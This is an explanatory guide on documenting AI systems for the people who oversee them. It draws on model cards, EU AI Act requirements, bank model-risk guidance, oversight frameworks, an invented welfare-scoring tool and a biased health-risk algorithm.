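# Documenting AI systems for the people who oversee them: what to explain about how a system works

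## What model documentation is and who oversees AI systems

Model documentation is a written account in which the makers of an AI model or system tell others what it does, what it is meant for, what data went into it, how often it is wrong and where it tends to fail. Some readers are engineers. Others have to decide whether to buy a system, whether to accept one of its outputs, or when to switch it off. Many of them have no training in AI, and the document may be their only source of information about how the system works.

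### Models, systems and the documents that come with them

A model is one part of an AI system, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The model is the trained mathematical component that takes in data and produces an estimate, a label or a piece of text. The system is the model plus everything around it that makes it usable. In a hypothetical tool that ranks welfare claims for investigation, the model turns the facts of a claim into a score. The system also includes the software that fetches the claimant's records, the cut-off score above which a claim goes to an investigator, and the screen on which the investigator sees it. The system could do harm even if the model were sound, for instance because somebody set the cut-off badly, and a document that covered only the model would miss that problem.

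*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines two more terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person using the system under its own authority, except for private use. In the invented welfare example, a software company would be the provider and the benefits office the deployer. If the company had built on a third firm's model, the information the office's staff need would have to pass from that firm to the company and then to the office, and could be lost at either step.

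This information comes in three main kinds of document. A model card is a short, structured document on one trained model, covering its intended use, data, test results and limits. The model's developers write it, mostly for other developers and for organisations choosing between models. A system card is longer and covers a model together with its safeguards and deployment. AI laboratories publish system cards for customers, researchers and officials when they release a model. Instructions for use are the only one of the three written by definition for the deployer. The provider uses them to explain a system's intended purpose and proper use, and EU law requires them for high-risk systems.

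### Where the practice came from

US bank supervisors asked for documents of this kind years before anyone wrote a model card. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. They defined model risk as the potential for bad consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. They gave two main causes: a model may contain fundamental errors, or people may use it wrongly or misunderstand its limitations and assumptions.

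Documentation bears most directly on misuse and misunderstanding. The supervisors expected banks to describe their models in enough detail "to allow parties unfamiliar with a model to understand how the model operates", along with its limitations and key assumptions. This is a demanding test, and a good one, because it depends on whether the reader understands the documentation, so a technically complete file fails if a newcomer cannot follow it.

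On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has a two-sentence paragraph on documentation, about keeping operations going, tracking recommendations and exceptions, and fixing faulty models. It no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with the model. The agencies still want people who use a model to understand its limits, which preserves part of the earlier aim, but no longer as a standard for judging documents. They also promise not to criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance. Like most deployers, a bank that buys a model may never see the code, data or method behind it, and the agencies acknowledge this difficulty.

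SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use both. By the autumn, the OCC (2026) had written a framework for its bank examiners that covers both under the name "super intelligence", a term taken from a recent executive order. One of the framework's sixteen components is documentation and auditability. The OCC offers the components as considerations for examiners to weigh and expects to revise them regularly.

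### The model card

The model card, proposed by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, grew out of a different problem, the repeated discovery that commercial AI products worked much worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. These faults came to light only after release, and what documentation existed told buyers very little about performance. Electronics makers, by contrast, had long shipped components with datasheets showing how each part behaved under different test conditions.

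Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar record for models, called a model card. It is released with the model and breaks test results down by group. The format has nine sections and runs to one or two pages. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019 and filled in two cards as examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What it is for | In the smile-detector card |
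|---|---|---|
| Model details | Identifies the developer, date, version and type of model, so that readers can match known faults to the right version and spot conflicts of interest | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network (a common design for image recognition) |
| Intended use | Tells readers which uses and users the developers had in mind, and which uses to avoid | Fun applications such as cartoon smiles, or describing photos to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
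| Factors | Names the groups, equipment and surroundings that could change performance, and which of these the developers tested | Tested: age and gender. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting, humidity |
| Metrics | Explains the choice of performance measures and thresholds, and how uncertain the figures are | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
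| Evaluation data | Describes the test data and the reason for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | Describes what the model learned from, or at least the mix of groups if the data are confidential | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Gives the results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as age with gender | "Smiling" labels were wrong far more often for older men than for other groups |
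| Ethical considerations | Sets out sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them | The faces belong to public figures, and the developers inferred no new information about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Holds whatever remains: missing groups, further tests, advice on use | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

Even for a system as simple as a smile detector, a model card can give useful explanations and advice. The card supports its warning about emotion by explaining that the people who labelled the training photographs judged how a face looked and had no information on what the person felt. The card also includes advice, based on the error rates, that a reader with no training in statistics could act on. Because the model missed more real smiles among men and wrongly detected smiles on older men, Mitchell and colleagues suggested that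 it might not suit a diverse group of users. They suggested it would work best where finding a smile matters more than recognizing that there isn't one, such as picking out fun moments from an album.

The format's inventors acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail).

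Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups of readers for model cards, from developers to policymakers to the people a model affects. None of the seven has the job of watching a live system and overruling it, although practitioners who track a model's performance over time come close. Model cards have since become much more common. *What's documented in AI?* (February 2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But the intended readership seems to have narrowed. Google's web page on the format, *Model Cards*, now describes the cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", though it adds that companies, regulators and end users can also learn from them. Someone who has to oversee a system will probably need a different document or a heavily adapted card.

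### Who the overseers are

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of overseeing AI systems. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Oversight personnel are the people an organisation assigns to monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong, which excludes a colleague who happens to notice an odd result.

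Overseeing a system also differs from using it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a mental health support chatbot. The patient who talks to it is the user, and the overseer is whoever monitors the conversations for danger, such as talk of suicide. But one person can hold both roles, which is common enough in hospitals that Gaube and colleagues made it their main example.

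The example is an AI tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. It marks suspicious regions, gives a probability of bleeding and can move urgent-looking cases up the list. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight for it.

- **Real-time oversight** concerns single outputs. The radiologist reporting on a scan compares the tool's flag with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and may override the tool, ask for a second opinion or alert the surgeons.
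- **Systemic oversight** concerns patterns across many cases. Senior radiologists and clinical safety staff look at alert rates, clusters of overrides and changes after a software update. They can restrict the tool to certain patients, have the vendor retrain it, or suspend it.
- **Compliance oversight** concerns rules and contracts. Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies check whether the hospital uses the tool as approved, and they can demand corrections or withdraw the approval.

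People in all three layers repeat the same steps. They monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then check what the intervention did. They also pass on problems they can't fix themselves. For example, a radiologist can reject one bad flag but can't retrain the model, so a run of bad flags has to go to the systemic layer.

Almost none of these people build AI. The radiologist is an expert on brains. In another of the framework's cases, an AI system scores recorded job interviews, and the real-time overseer is a hiring manager with some training in how to read the score. In a third, an algorithm adjusts the insulin that a pump delivers to people with type 1 diabetes, and the overseers are the patients themselves, sometimes with parents or school nurses. They all need what Ditz and colleagues, following earlier work, call epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the system, and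 of what their own interventions will do, to notice failures. Documentation can supply some of that knowledge, but not the authority to act or the time to look, which overseers need just as much.

The framework is a vocabulary and a template, and nobody has yet shown that using it reduces harm. Its developers tried it on four domains and wrote up the cases themselves. They found it useful for exposing gaps. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

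### Deciding by risk, and five terms

Overseers can't check everything with equal care, so they have to base their decisions on risk, which the EU AI Act defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. They weigh that risk against the downsides of acting. The radiologist could delay surgery for a bleeding patient by ignoring a correct flag, or cause unnecessary treatment by following a false one, and rechecking a scan leaves less time for the next. At the systemic layer, a small fault that repeats across thousands of scans may matter more than one dramatic error.

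An overseer can learn little about a system's risk from how advanced its technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following program with authority to start payments could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Descriptions of a system's errors often use the terms threshold, recall and precision. The scan tool produces a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which the tool flags a scan. Recall is the share of true cases that the system flags, such as the share of scans showing bleeding that the tool catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the tool catches more real bleeds but also raises more false alarms.

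Where to set a model's decision threshold depends on which errors matter most, and to whom. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching may want few misses and the people being watched may want few false alarms. They advise developers to report all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized.

The base rate is the share of true cases among all the cases the system processes. When true cases are rare, even a good system can produce mostly false alarms, so a tool that did well in a specialist stroke unit may perform worse in a general ward, where strokes are rarer.

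Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Gaube and colleagues list it among the dangers of real-time oversight for both the scan tool and the insulin pump. For example, a patient using the pump may feel shaky and sweaty, which are signs of low blood sugar, but trust the reading on the screen instead.

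## Working out which decisions the document must support

A document for the people who oversee an AI system has to start from the decisions they will make, because those decisions determine which facts they need. People who document a system usually start instead with the facts they have, such as the model's design and its test scores.

The invented welfare tool shows how to do this. A benefits office has bought it from a software company. The office receives about 10,000 claims a month, and for each one the tool collects the claim form, the claimant's payment history and any changes the claimant has reported. A model trained on past investigations uses this information to score the claim from 0 to 100. The higher the score, the more likely an investigation is to find an overpayment. Claims that score 70 or more, about 500 a month, go onto a list. A caseworker opens each one and either starts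 an investigation or clears the claim. Investigations hold up payments for several weeks, so a false alarm can leave a claimant without rent money.

A caseworker, a team manager and a compliance officer at the office need a document about this invented tool. Each works at one of the three layers of oversight. The table lists their main decisions.

| Reader | Decision | Question it turns on | Fact that answers it |
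|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Accept a flag or override it | Could something the tool can't see explain this claim? | Which records the tool reads, how old they are, and what it never receives, such as a claimant's letters |
| Caseworker | Escalate a run of odd flags | Is this a single mistake or a fault? | Descriptions of known faults, and the name of the person to tell |
| Team manager | Raise or lower the threshold | How many more false alarms is each extra overpayment worth? | Recall, precision and monthly flags at several thresholds, from tests on similar claims |
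| Team manager | Halt the tool | Has its behaviour changed since the tests? | The normal range of flags and overrides per week, the steps for stopping, and how staff sort claims without it |
| Compliance officer | Approve the purchase or refuse to buy | Did the company test the tool for this use, on people like our claimants? | Intended purpose, test results by group, and who ran the tests |
| Compliance officer | Suspend the tool and report it | Could ordinary use be harming people? | Known circumstances that lead to harm, how to read the logs, and whom to notify |

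Filling in such a table can show that nobody has some of the necessary facts. If the company tested the invented tool only at a threshold of 70, the team manager can't know what a threshold of 60 would do, and the company should test that threshold before it writes the document. Other facts can only come from the office. The company can explain how to switch the tool off, but the office has to decide what happens to the waiting claims.

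Some facts that take up a lot of space in technical documents matter little to a particular reader. A caseworker can do almost nothing with the tool's recall, because the overpayments the tool misses never reach the list. Precision is much more useful to them, since it indicates how many of the flags on their screen are likely to be right.

### What EU law expects overseers to be able to do

EU law contains a similar list of decisions for high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those built into certain regulated products and stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The invented welfare tool would probably count as high-risk because it affects access to essential services.

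*Article 14* of the EU AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, 27 July 2026) lists five things that a provider must enable oversight personnel to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". *Article 13* sets the minimum contents of the instructions for use. The table matches those contents to the five things and adds what staff using the invented tool could still lack.

| Overseers must be able to (Article 14(4)) | Contents the instructions must have (Article 13(3)) | What staff could still lack |
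|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Intended purpose; tested accuracy and what could affect it; foreseeable risks; planned changes; maintenance; how to use the logs | What normal operation looks like, such as the usual number of flags a week |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Oversight measures in general, with nothing specific to this bias | Practice at catching wrong outputs |
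| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Where applicable, information for interpreting and explaining the output; technical aids to interpretation | A plain statement of what the model learned to predict |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Oversight measures; circumstances that may lead to risk | Who may override, how long it takes, and what a wrong override costs |
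| (e) Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | Oversight measures | What happens to waiting claims, and who may restart the tool |

The required instructions help overseers most with understanding the system and least with acting on it. For overriding and stopping the system, the instructions need only describe "the human oversight measures", and a provider could satisfy that wording with one sentence about a stop button.

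Article 14 also has a gap. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that its list never mentions the system's input, although understanding the input can matter as much as understanding the output. Article 13 partly fills this gap by requiring the instructions to give specifications for the input data, but only "when appropriate". These specifications are clearly appropriate for the invented tool, since a caseworker's best reason to override a flag will often be something missing from the records. The same qualifier applies to performance figures for particular groups, which a compliance officer may need most.

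Two decisions from the office's table have no counterpart in either article. One is moving the threshold. The provider has to report accuracy, but Article 13 doesn't expressly require results at more than one threshold. The other is refusing to buy. The instructions must accompany the system, so they may arrive after the office has signed the contract. A compliance officer would be wise to ask for them before signing.

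A written warning is probably a weak response to automation bias. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, suggests a "forced error" mode in its guide to human oversight. The provider builds the mode to produce deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it in testing and training, never in live operation. In one of the guide's made-up examples, a system that grants aid to families proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice, mark the error and enter the right range. An office could use the results to see how closely its staff check outputs. The document's writer could also include examples of the errors people miss, which would be better than a warning.

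Both the provider and the deployer have to address the forced-error mode, and Article 14 provides for such a split. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The document should state which are which. If the company behind the invented tool assumes that somebody at the office reviews overrides every week, it has to tell the office, or the review might not happen.

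### The technical file has a different reader

Besides the instructions for use, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation, often called the technical file. National authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries designate to check products against the rules, use it to decide whether the system complies with the law.

The file is much larger than the instructions. According to *Annex IV* of the Act, it covers the system's general logic, its design choices and their rationale, its architecture, the origin and labelling of its data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The provider must also justify its performance metrics and assess which oversight measures the system needs. The file includes a copy of the instructions for use, so the authorities get both documents, while the Act guarantees the deployer only the instructions.

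Overseers would benefit from knowing one item in the file, what the system "is designed to optimise for". In the invented tool, the model learned to predict whether an investigation would find an overpayment. An overpayment can result from an honest mistake or from the office's own error, so a caseworker who reads a high score as a sign of fraud has misunderstood it. A careful provider would explain this in the instructions, as a limitation or as help with interpreting the output. But Article 13 doesn't list what the system optimises for as a separate item, so a provider who follows its list could leave that information in the file, where the caseworker will never see it.

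The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized enterprises, and slightly larger companies known as small mid-caps, provide the information required for the file on a simplified form. The Commission must create this form, and notified bodies must accept it. The consolidated *Article 11* also lets the Commission amend Annex IV as technology changes. Article 13 has no simplified version, so a small company must write instructions to the same standard as a large one.

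The provider may depend on information from a supplier, such as another firm whose model it builds on. The amended Act requires the provider and supplier to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The office's decision table could help here too, by giving the provider a list of questions to ask its supplier before signing.

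### What the deployer has to do with the instructions

*Article 26* requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and to monitor it on the basis of them, so the quality of the instructions affects how well deployers can carry out these duties. If the invented tool's instructions don't give a normal range for weekly flags, the team manager can watch the count but has nothing to compare it with.

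If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The staff who do this need the contact details, a description of the warning signs, and the logs, which the deployer must keep for at least six months.

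The deployer must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, which for the invented tool means every claimant it scores. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU's database, and may not use it if it isn't.

Most importantly for oversight, the deployer must choose people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The provider can't guarantee this, but it can state what competence the job requires. All providers and deployers also used to have a separate duty to ensure that their staff in general understood AI. The 2026 amendments reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, and made explicit that nobody has to guarantee a particular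 level of it. A writer therefore shouldn't assume that readers have learned the basic terms elsewhere.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, probably including the invented tool, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, which ends early if the provider significantly changes the design. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, so providers can already write documentation that follows it.

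Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still in development in December 2025, when AESIA published its non-binding guide to fill the gap. The July regulation again cites late standards as a cause, along with the slow creation of national authorities. Even a finished standard may not settle what counts as effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues expect that question to end up in court and warn that standards based on the vague wording of Article 14 might not hold up there.

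### Why knowledge isn't enough

The law requires effective oversight but doesn't define it. Sterz and colleagues define an overseer as effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

- **Causal power**: they can change the system or its effects in a way that matters.
- **Epistemic access**: they know enough about the situation they are deciding in.
- **Self-control**: they can choose a course of action and follow through on it. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could stay attentive.
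- **Fitting intentions**: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

Documentation mainly helps with epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues break this down into knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, its risks and benefits, the means of influencing it, the effects an intervention would have, and which of those effects are most desirable. Typical documentation covers the last three, which concern interventions, poorly, and a model card has no section for them. Overseers need only enough knowledge to achieve their aims, so a writer can justify leaving things out.

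An overseer who knows everything about a system but can't affect it can only watch harm happen. Sterz and colleagues call this person a mere observer. They also describe "pseudo-options", which seem to give the overseer power but make no difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Documentation can make this worse by presenting a pseudo-option as a real one. Suppose that, according to the invented tool's instructions, caseworkers can clear any flag, but the office's software puts cleared claims back on the list overnight. After reading the instructions, the compliance officer would believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist. Before describing an intervention, the writer should watch somebody carry it out and check what happened afterwards.

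An overseer may also have the power to intervene but find it impractical. Gaube and colleagues separate an overseer's capability, which includes authority, skill and willingness, from the feasibility of the intervention, which depends on factors such as effort, urgency and the consequences of delay. A caseworker with 40 flags to clear in a day may have full authority to question each one but no time to do it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reporting rules can have a similar effect, because people who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they could explain themselves. So a useful entry on overriding would state who may do it, how long it takes and what paperwork follows.

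People who lack power may even feel that they know less. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Feeling knowledgeable may differ from actually understanding, but the result is a reason to treat information and authority as connected problems.

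Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, though they caution against reading this as a legal rule. If they are right, an office that gives a caseworker an excellent document but no real power to override the system can't fairly blame the caseworker for the outcome.

Documents influence an overseer's intentions less than they influence the other three conditions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also correct unfairness in the system that ranks them, two duties that may conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, accepts the four conditions and adds that designers can encourage good intentions by making the work motivating. A document could help a little by explaining why the oversight matters.

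The four conditions are a conceptual proposal and were not tested on working overseers. Words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" deliberately leave a lot to judgement because different systems need different degrees of oversight. The conditions are still useful as a checklist for a writer because they separate the problems that better text could solve from those that need a different job description or a button that works.

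### What compliance templates offer

Providers can find many ready-made formats for the technical file. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the most thorough, a set of three open-source templates.

The data template records where a dataset came from, how people cleaned and labelled it, its likely biases, and who may access it. The model template covers intended and unsuitable uses, architecture, training, test results, bias and explanation methods. The application template describes the whole system, including deployment, monitoring, risks and incidents. Its human oversight section covers override options, training and the system's weaknesses. Each template refers to the others, so each team documents only the part it is responsible for.

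Lucaj and colleagues tried the templates on three real cases. The data template described a set of skin-tone labels for customers' photographs at an online clothing retailer, and showed that most customers had light skin. The model template described a model that traces people's outlines in photographs so that the retailer can estimate their measurements. The model did equally well across genders and skin tones but somewhat worse on certain body shapes. Even then, its average error was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. The document still usefully warned developers that small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of the system, so they should test the whole system across body shapes too. The application template described a system that monitors construction sites through cameras and sensors and raises an alert when someone enters a danger zone or isn't wearing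 protective equipment.

The team also interviewed 15 people and revised the templates in three rounds. Eight complained about duplicated information, and seven found the full set of templates overwhelming for someone with one specific task. Thirteen didn't know what documentation the AI Act requires, and one developer said it was hard to predict how people might misuse a system. The revisions added worked examples, advice on protecting trade secrets, and notes on who should document what.

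These trials suggest that the templates can help a provider assemble the technical file, but they provide very little evidence about overseers. The interviewees were mostly researchers and developers, with two lawyers and a few managers, and none took part as an overseer of a live system. No construction supervisor tried using the site-safety document to make a decision. Lucaj and colleagues wanted the templates to serve every group involved in an AI system, and they recommend on-screen summaries that readers can expand. But people who build AI for a living found the set overwhelming, so a site supervisor probably would too.

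### One document for every reader

The most common mistake is to write a single document for everybody. A text complete enough for a compliance officer can't be concise enough for a caseworker with 40 flags to clear. The mistake is understandable, because one text takes less work to maintain and seems less likely to contain contradictions. Article 13 also seems to encourage it by requiring instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" without distinguishing between readers at the deployer.

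Documentation often follows the order of the system's development, from data to model to tests to deployment, so what the reader has to do comes near the end. AESIA's guide lists 32 documents and manuals that could help show compliance with the oversight rules, and the description of how to interrupt the system comes last.

Another symptom is advice that isn't addressed to a particular reader. "Users should exercise appropriate caution" could be meant for the caseworker or the team manager, and neither could act on it. The invented tool's document might also give an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single figure. A developer can use it to compare two models, but the team manager can't tell from it whether the tool mostly misses overpayments or mostly flags people wrongly. At the office, a likely sign of trouble is a one-page summary that staff have written and passed around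 without the company checking it.

AESIA's aid example is more promising. Officials get a plain-language account of how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families get similar results. Technicians get the same information in technical terms. Families get the reasons for their result and, if they were refused aid, what would have to change for them to qualify. All three accounts draw on the same facts about the system, so they need not contradict one another.

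A writer can check a draft against the decision table by finding the sentence that answers each row's question. If a row has no such sentence, the draft has a gap. The writer then checks which decision each sentence supports and can move any that support none to the technical file. For the caseworker's two decisions about the invented tool, the remaining text might fit on a single page.

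## Explaining how the system works

The caseworker, team manager and compliance officer in the invented welfare example all need to know something about how the tool gets from the data about a claim to a consequence for the claimant. The easiest way to explain this to a newcomer is to follow one case through the system.

The table does this for the invented tool, with some more made-up details. The last column gives one thing a reader might do differently after learning each fact.

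| Fact | For the invented tool | What a reader might do differently |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The claim form, reported changes and a payment history up to a month old; no letters or phone notes | The caseworker checks the letters before accepting a flag |
| What the model learned to predict | Whether an investigation would find an overpayment, whatever the cause | The caseworker doesn't treat a flag as a sign of fraud |
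| Whom the training data covers | Past claims that staff had chosen to investigate, few of them from self-employed people | The compliance officer asks for a separate test on self-employed claimants |
| What the output means | A score from 0 to 100 that ranks claims; 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance | The caseworker doesn't quote the score as a probability |
| Where the threshold sits | At 70, which puts about 500 claims a month on the list | The team manager reconsiders it when staff numbers change |
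| Which steps are fixed rules or human | A fixed rule lists every claim scoring 70 or more; a caseworker decides whether to investigate | The caseworker knows that nobody has checked the claim yet |
| Which safeguards surround it | The tool can't hold up a payment by itself | The team manager can leave it running while looking into a minor fault |
| When it is known to fail | Scores run too high for people with irregular hours, because frequent changes in income raise the score | The caseworker looks at the payslips first |
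| What changes with updates | The company retrains the model every January, so old and new scores aren't comparable | The team manager works out a new normal range for weekly flags |

A description of a system's inputs is often most useful for showing what the system does not consider. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and judges are instructed to weigh that themselves. Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the crime's seriousness could end up not weighing it at all.

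The people who enter the data also make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if staff mistyped 1% of them, more than half of the questionnaires would contain an error. So it helps to state who enters the data and where a reader can check it.

The training data needs a careful description because the people in it are rarely a fair sample of the people the system will score. The hypothetical tool was trained on past investigations, and staff had investigated only claims that looked odd to them, so it had few ordinary claims to learn from. If staff were more suspicious of one group than another, the model may have learned the same bias.

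Updates can make what staff have learned about a system out of date. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor can't assume that the newer one is right. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. He cites research in which people and AI together performed much worse after updates until the people adjusted. Two sites that retrain their copies of a system separately can also get different results for the same case. Documentation should therefore tell staff when updates happen and what will look different afterwards, and warn them to take extra care in the first weeks.

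### Deciding which facts to include

A provider could add hundreds of facts to the table. To decide whether to include one, the writer can ask whether the reader would act differently if that fact were different.

Suppose the compliance officer is deciding whether to approve the hypothetical tool and thinks there is a 15% chance that its prediction target is flawed. In arbitrary units, approving the tool is worth +10 to the office if the target is sound and −40 if it is flawed, because the office might investigate the wrong people for months before anyone noticed. Refusing is worth 0.

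Approving the tool without knowing about the target has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−40) = 2.5. An officer who knew about the target first would approve a sound tool and refuse a flawed one, for an expected value of 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5. Knowing about the target is therefore worth the difference, 6.

The officer would make the same decision whether the model had ten thousand parameters (the adjustable values inside it) or ten million. Including the number in the document therefore doesn't help the officer, and may waste their time.

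Bad writing makes the fact less valuable. If the document describes the target so vaguely that the officer would spot only half of the flaws, the same calculation gives an expected result of 5.5 instead of 8.5, and the fact is worth 3 instead of 6.

A fact's value also depends on how unsure the reader is. If the chance of a flaw were 2%, approving without the fact would usually be right, and the fact would be worth 0.8. Its value peaks at 8 when the chance is 20%, because approving and refusing are then equally good choices without it. Nobody will have exact figures for a real tool, but rough guesses are usually enough to distinguish a useful fact, like the target, from a less useful one, like the parameter count. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) takes a related approach, using decision theory to evaluate explanations.

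The test can go wrong when facts matter only in combination. A caseworker might do nothing differently after learning only that the invented tool's payment records can be a month old, or only that the office corrected a batch of payments last week. But a caseworker who knew both would be suspicious of this week's flags. A writer should therefore test related facts together before cutting any of them.

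### A health tool that predicted the wrong thing

Organisations often can't train a model on exactly what they care about, so they train it on a proxy target, a measurable stand-in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example of how this can go wrong. It examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The paper doesn't name the tool or its developer (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

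The tool used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. A score in the top 3% put a patient forward for the programme automatically. A score in the top 45% sent the case to the patient's doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

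Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outsiders rarely get: the tool's inputs, scores and target, and the patients' outcomes. Their sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared Black and White patients with the same score on how ill they were and how much their care cost.

At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But their costs were about the same, so the tool was predicting costs as its developers had trained it to. The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons for this, including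 poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

A simulation of a fairer tool estimated the effect on patients. It replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

One sentence explaining that the score predicted costs would have given a compliance officer reason to ask whether some patients get less care than they need. Ordinary accuracy figures would not have warned a buyer. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly points out that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care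 people use.

It is less clear that the sentence would have helped the doctors. They saw extra information about the patients referred to them, but corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have raised the figure to 26.9%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. That is plausible, but Obermeyer and colleagues didn't test whether telling the doctors about the target changed their decisions.

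Changing the target reduced the bias. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict something different, and compared the patients who scored in the top 3%. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, so the problem was probably not limited to one hospital. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

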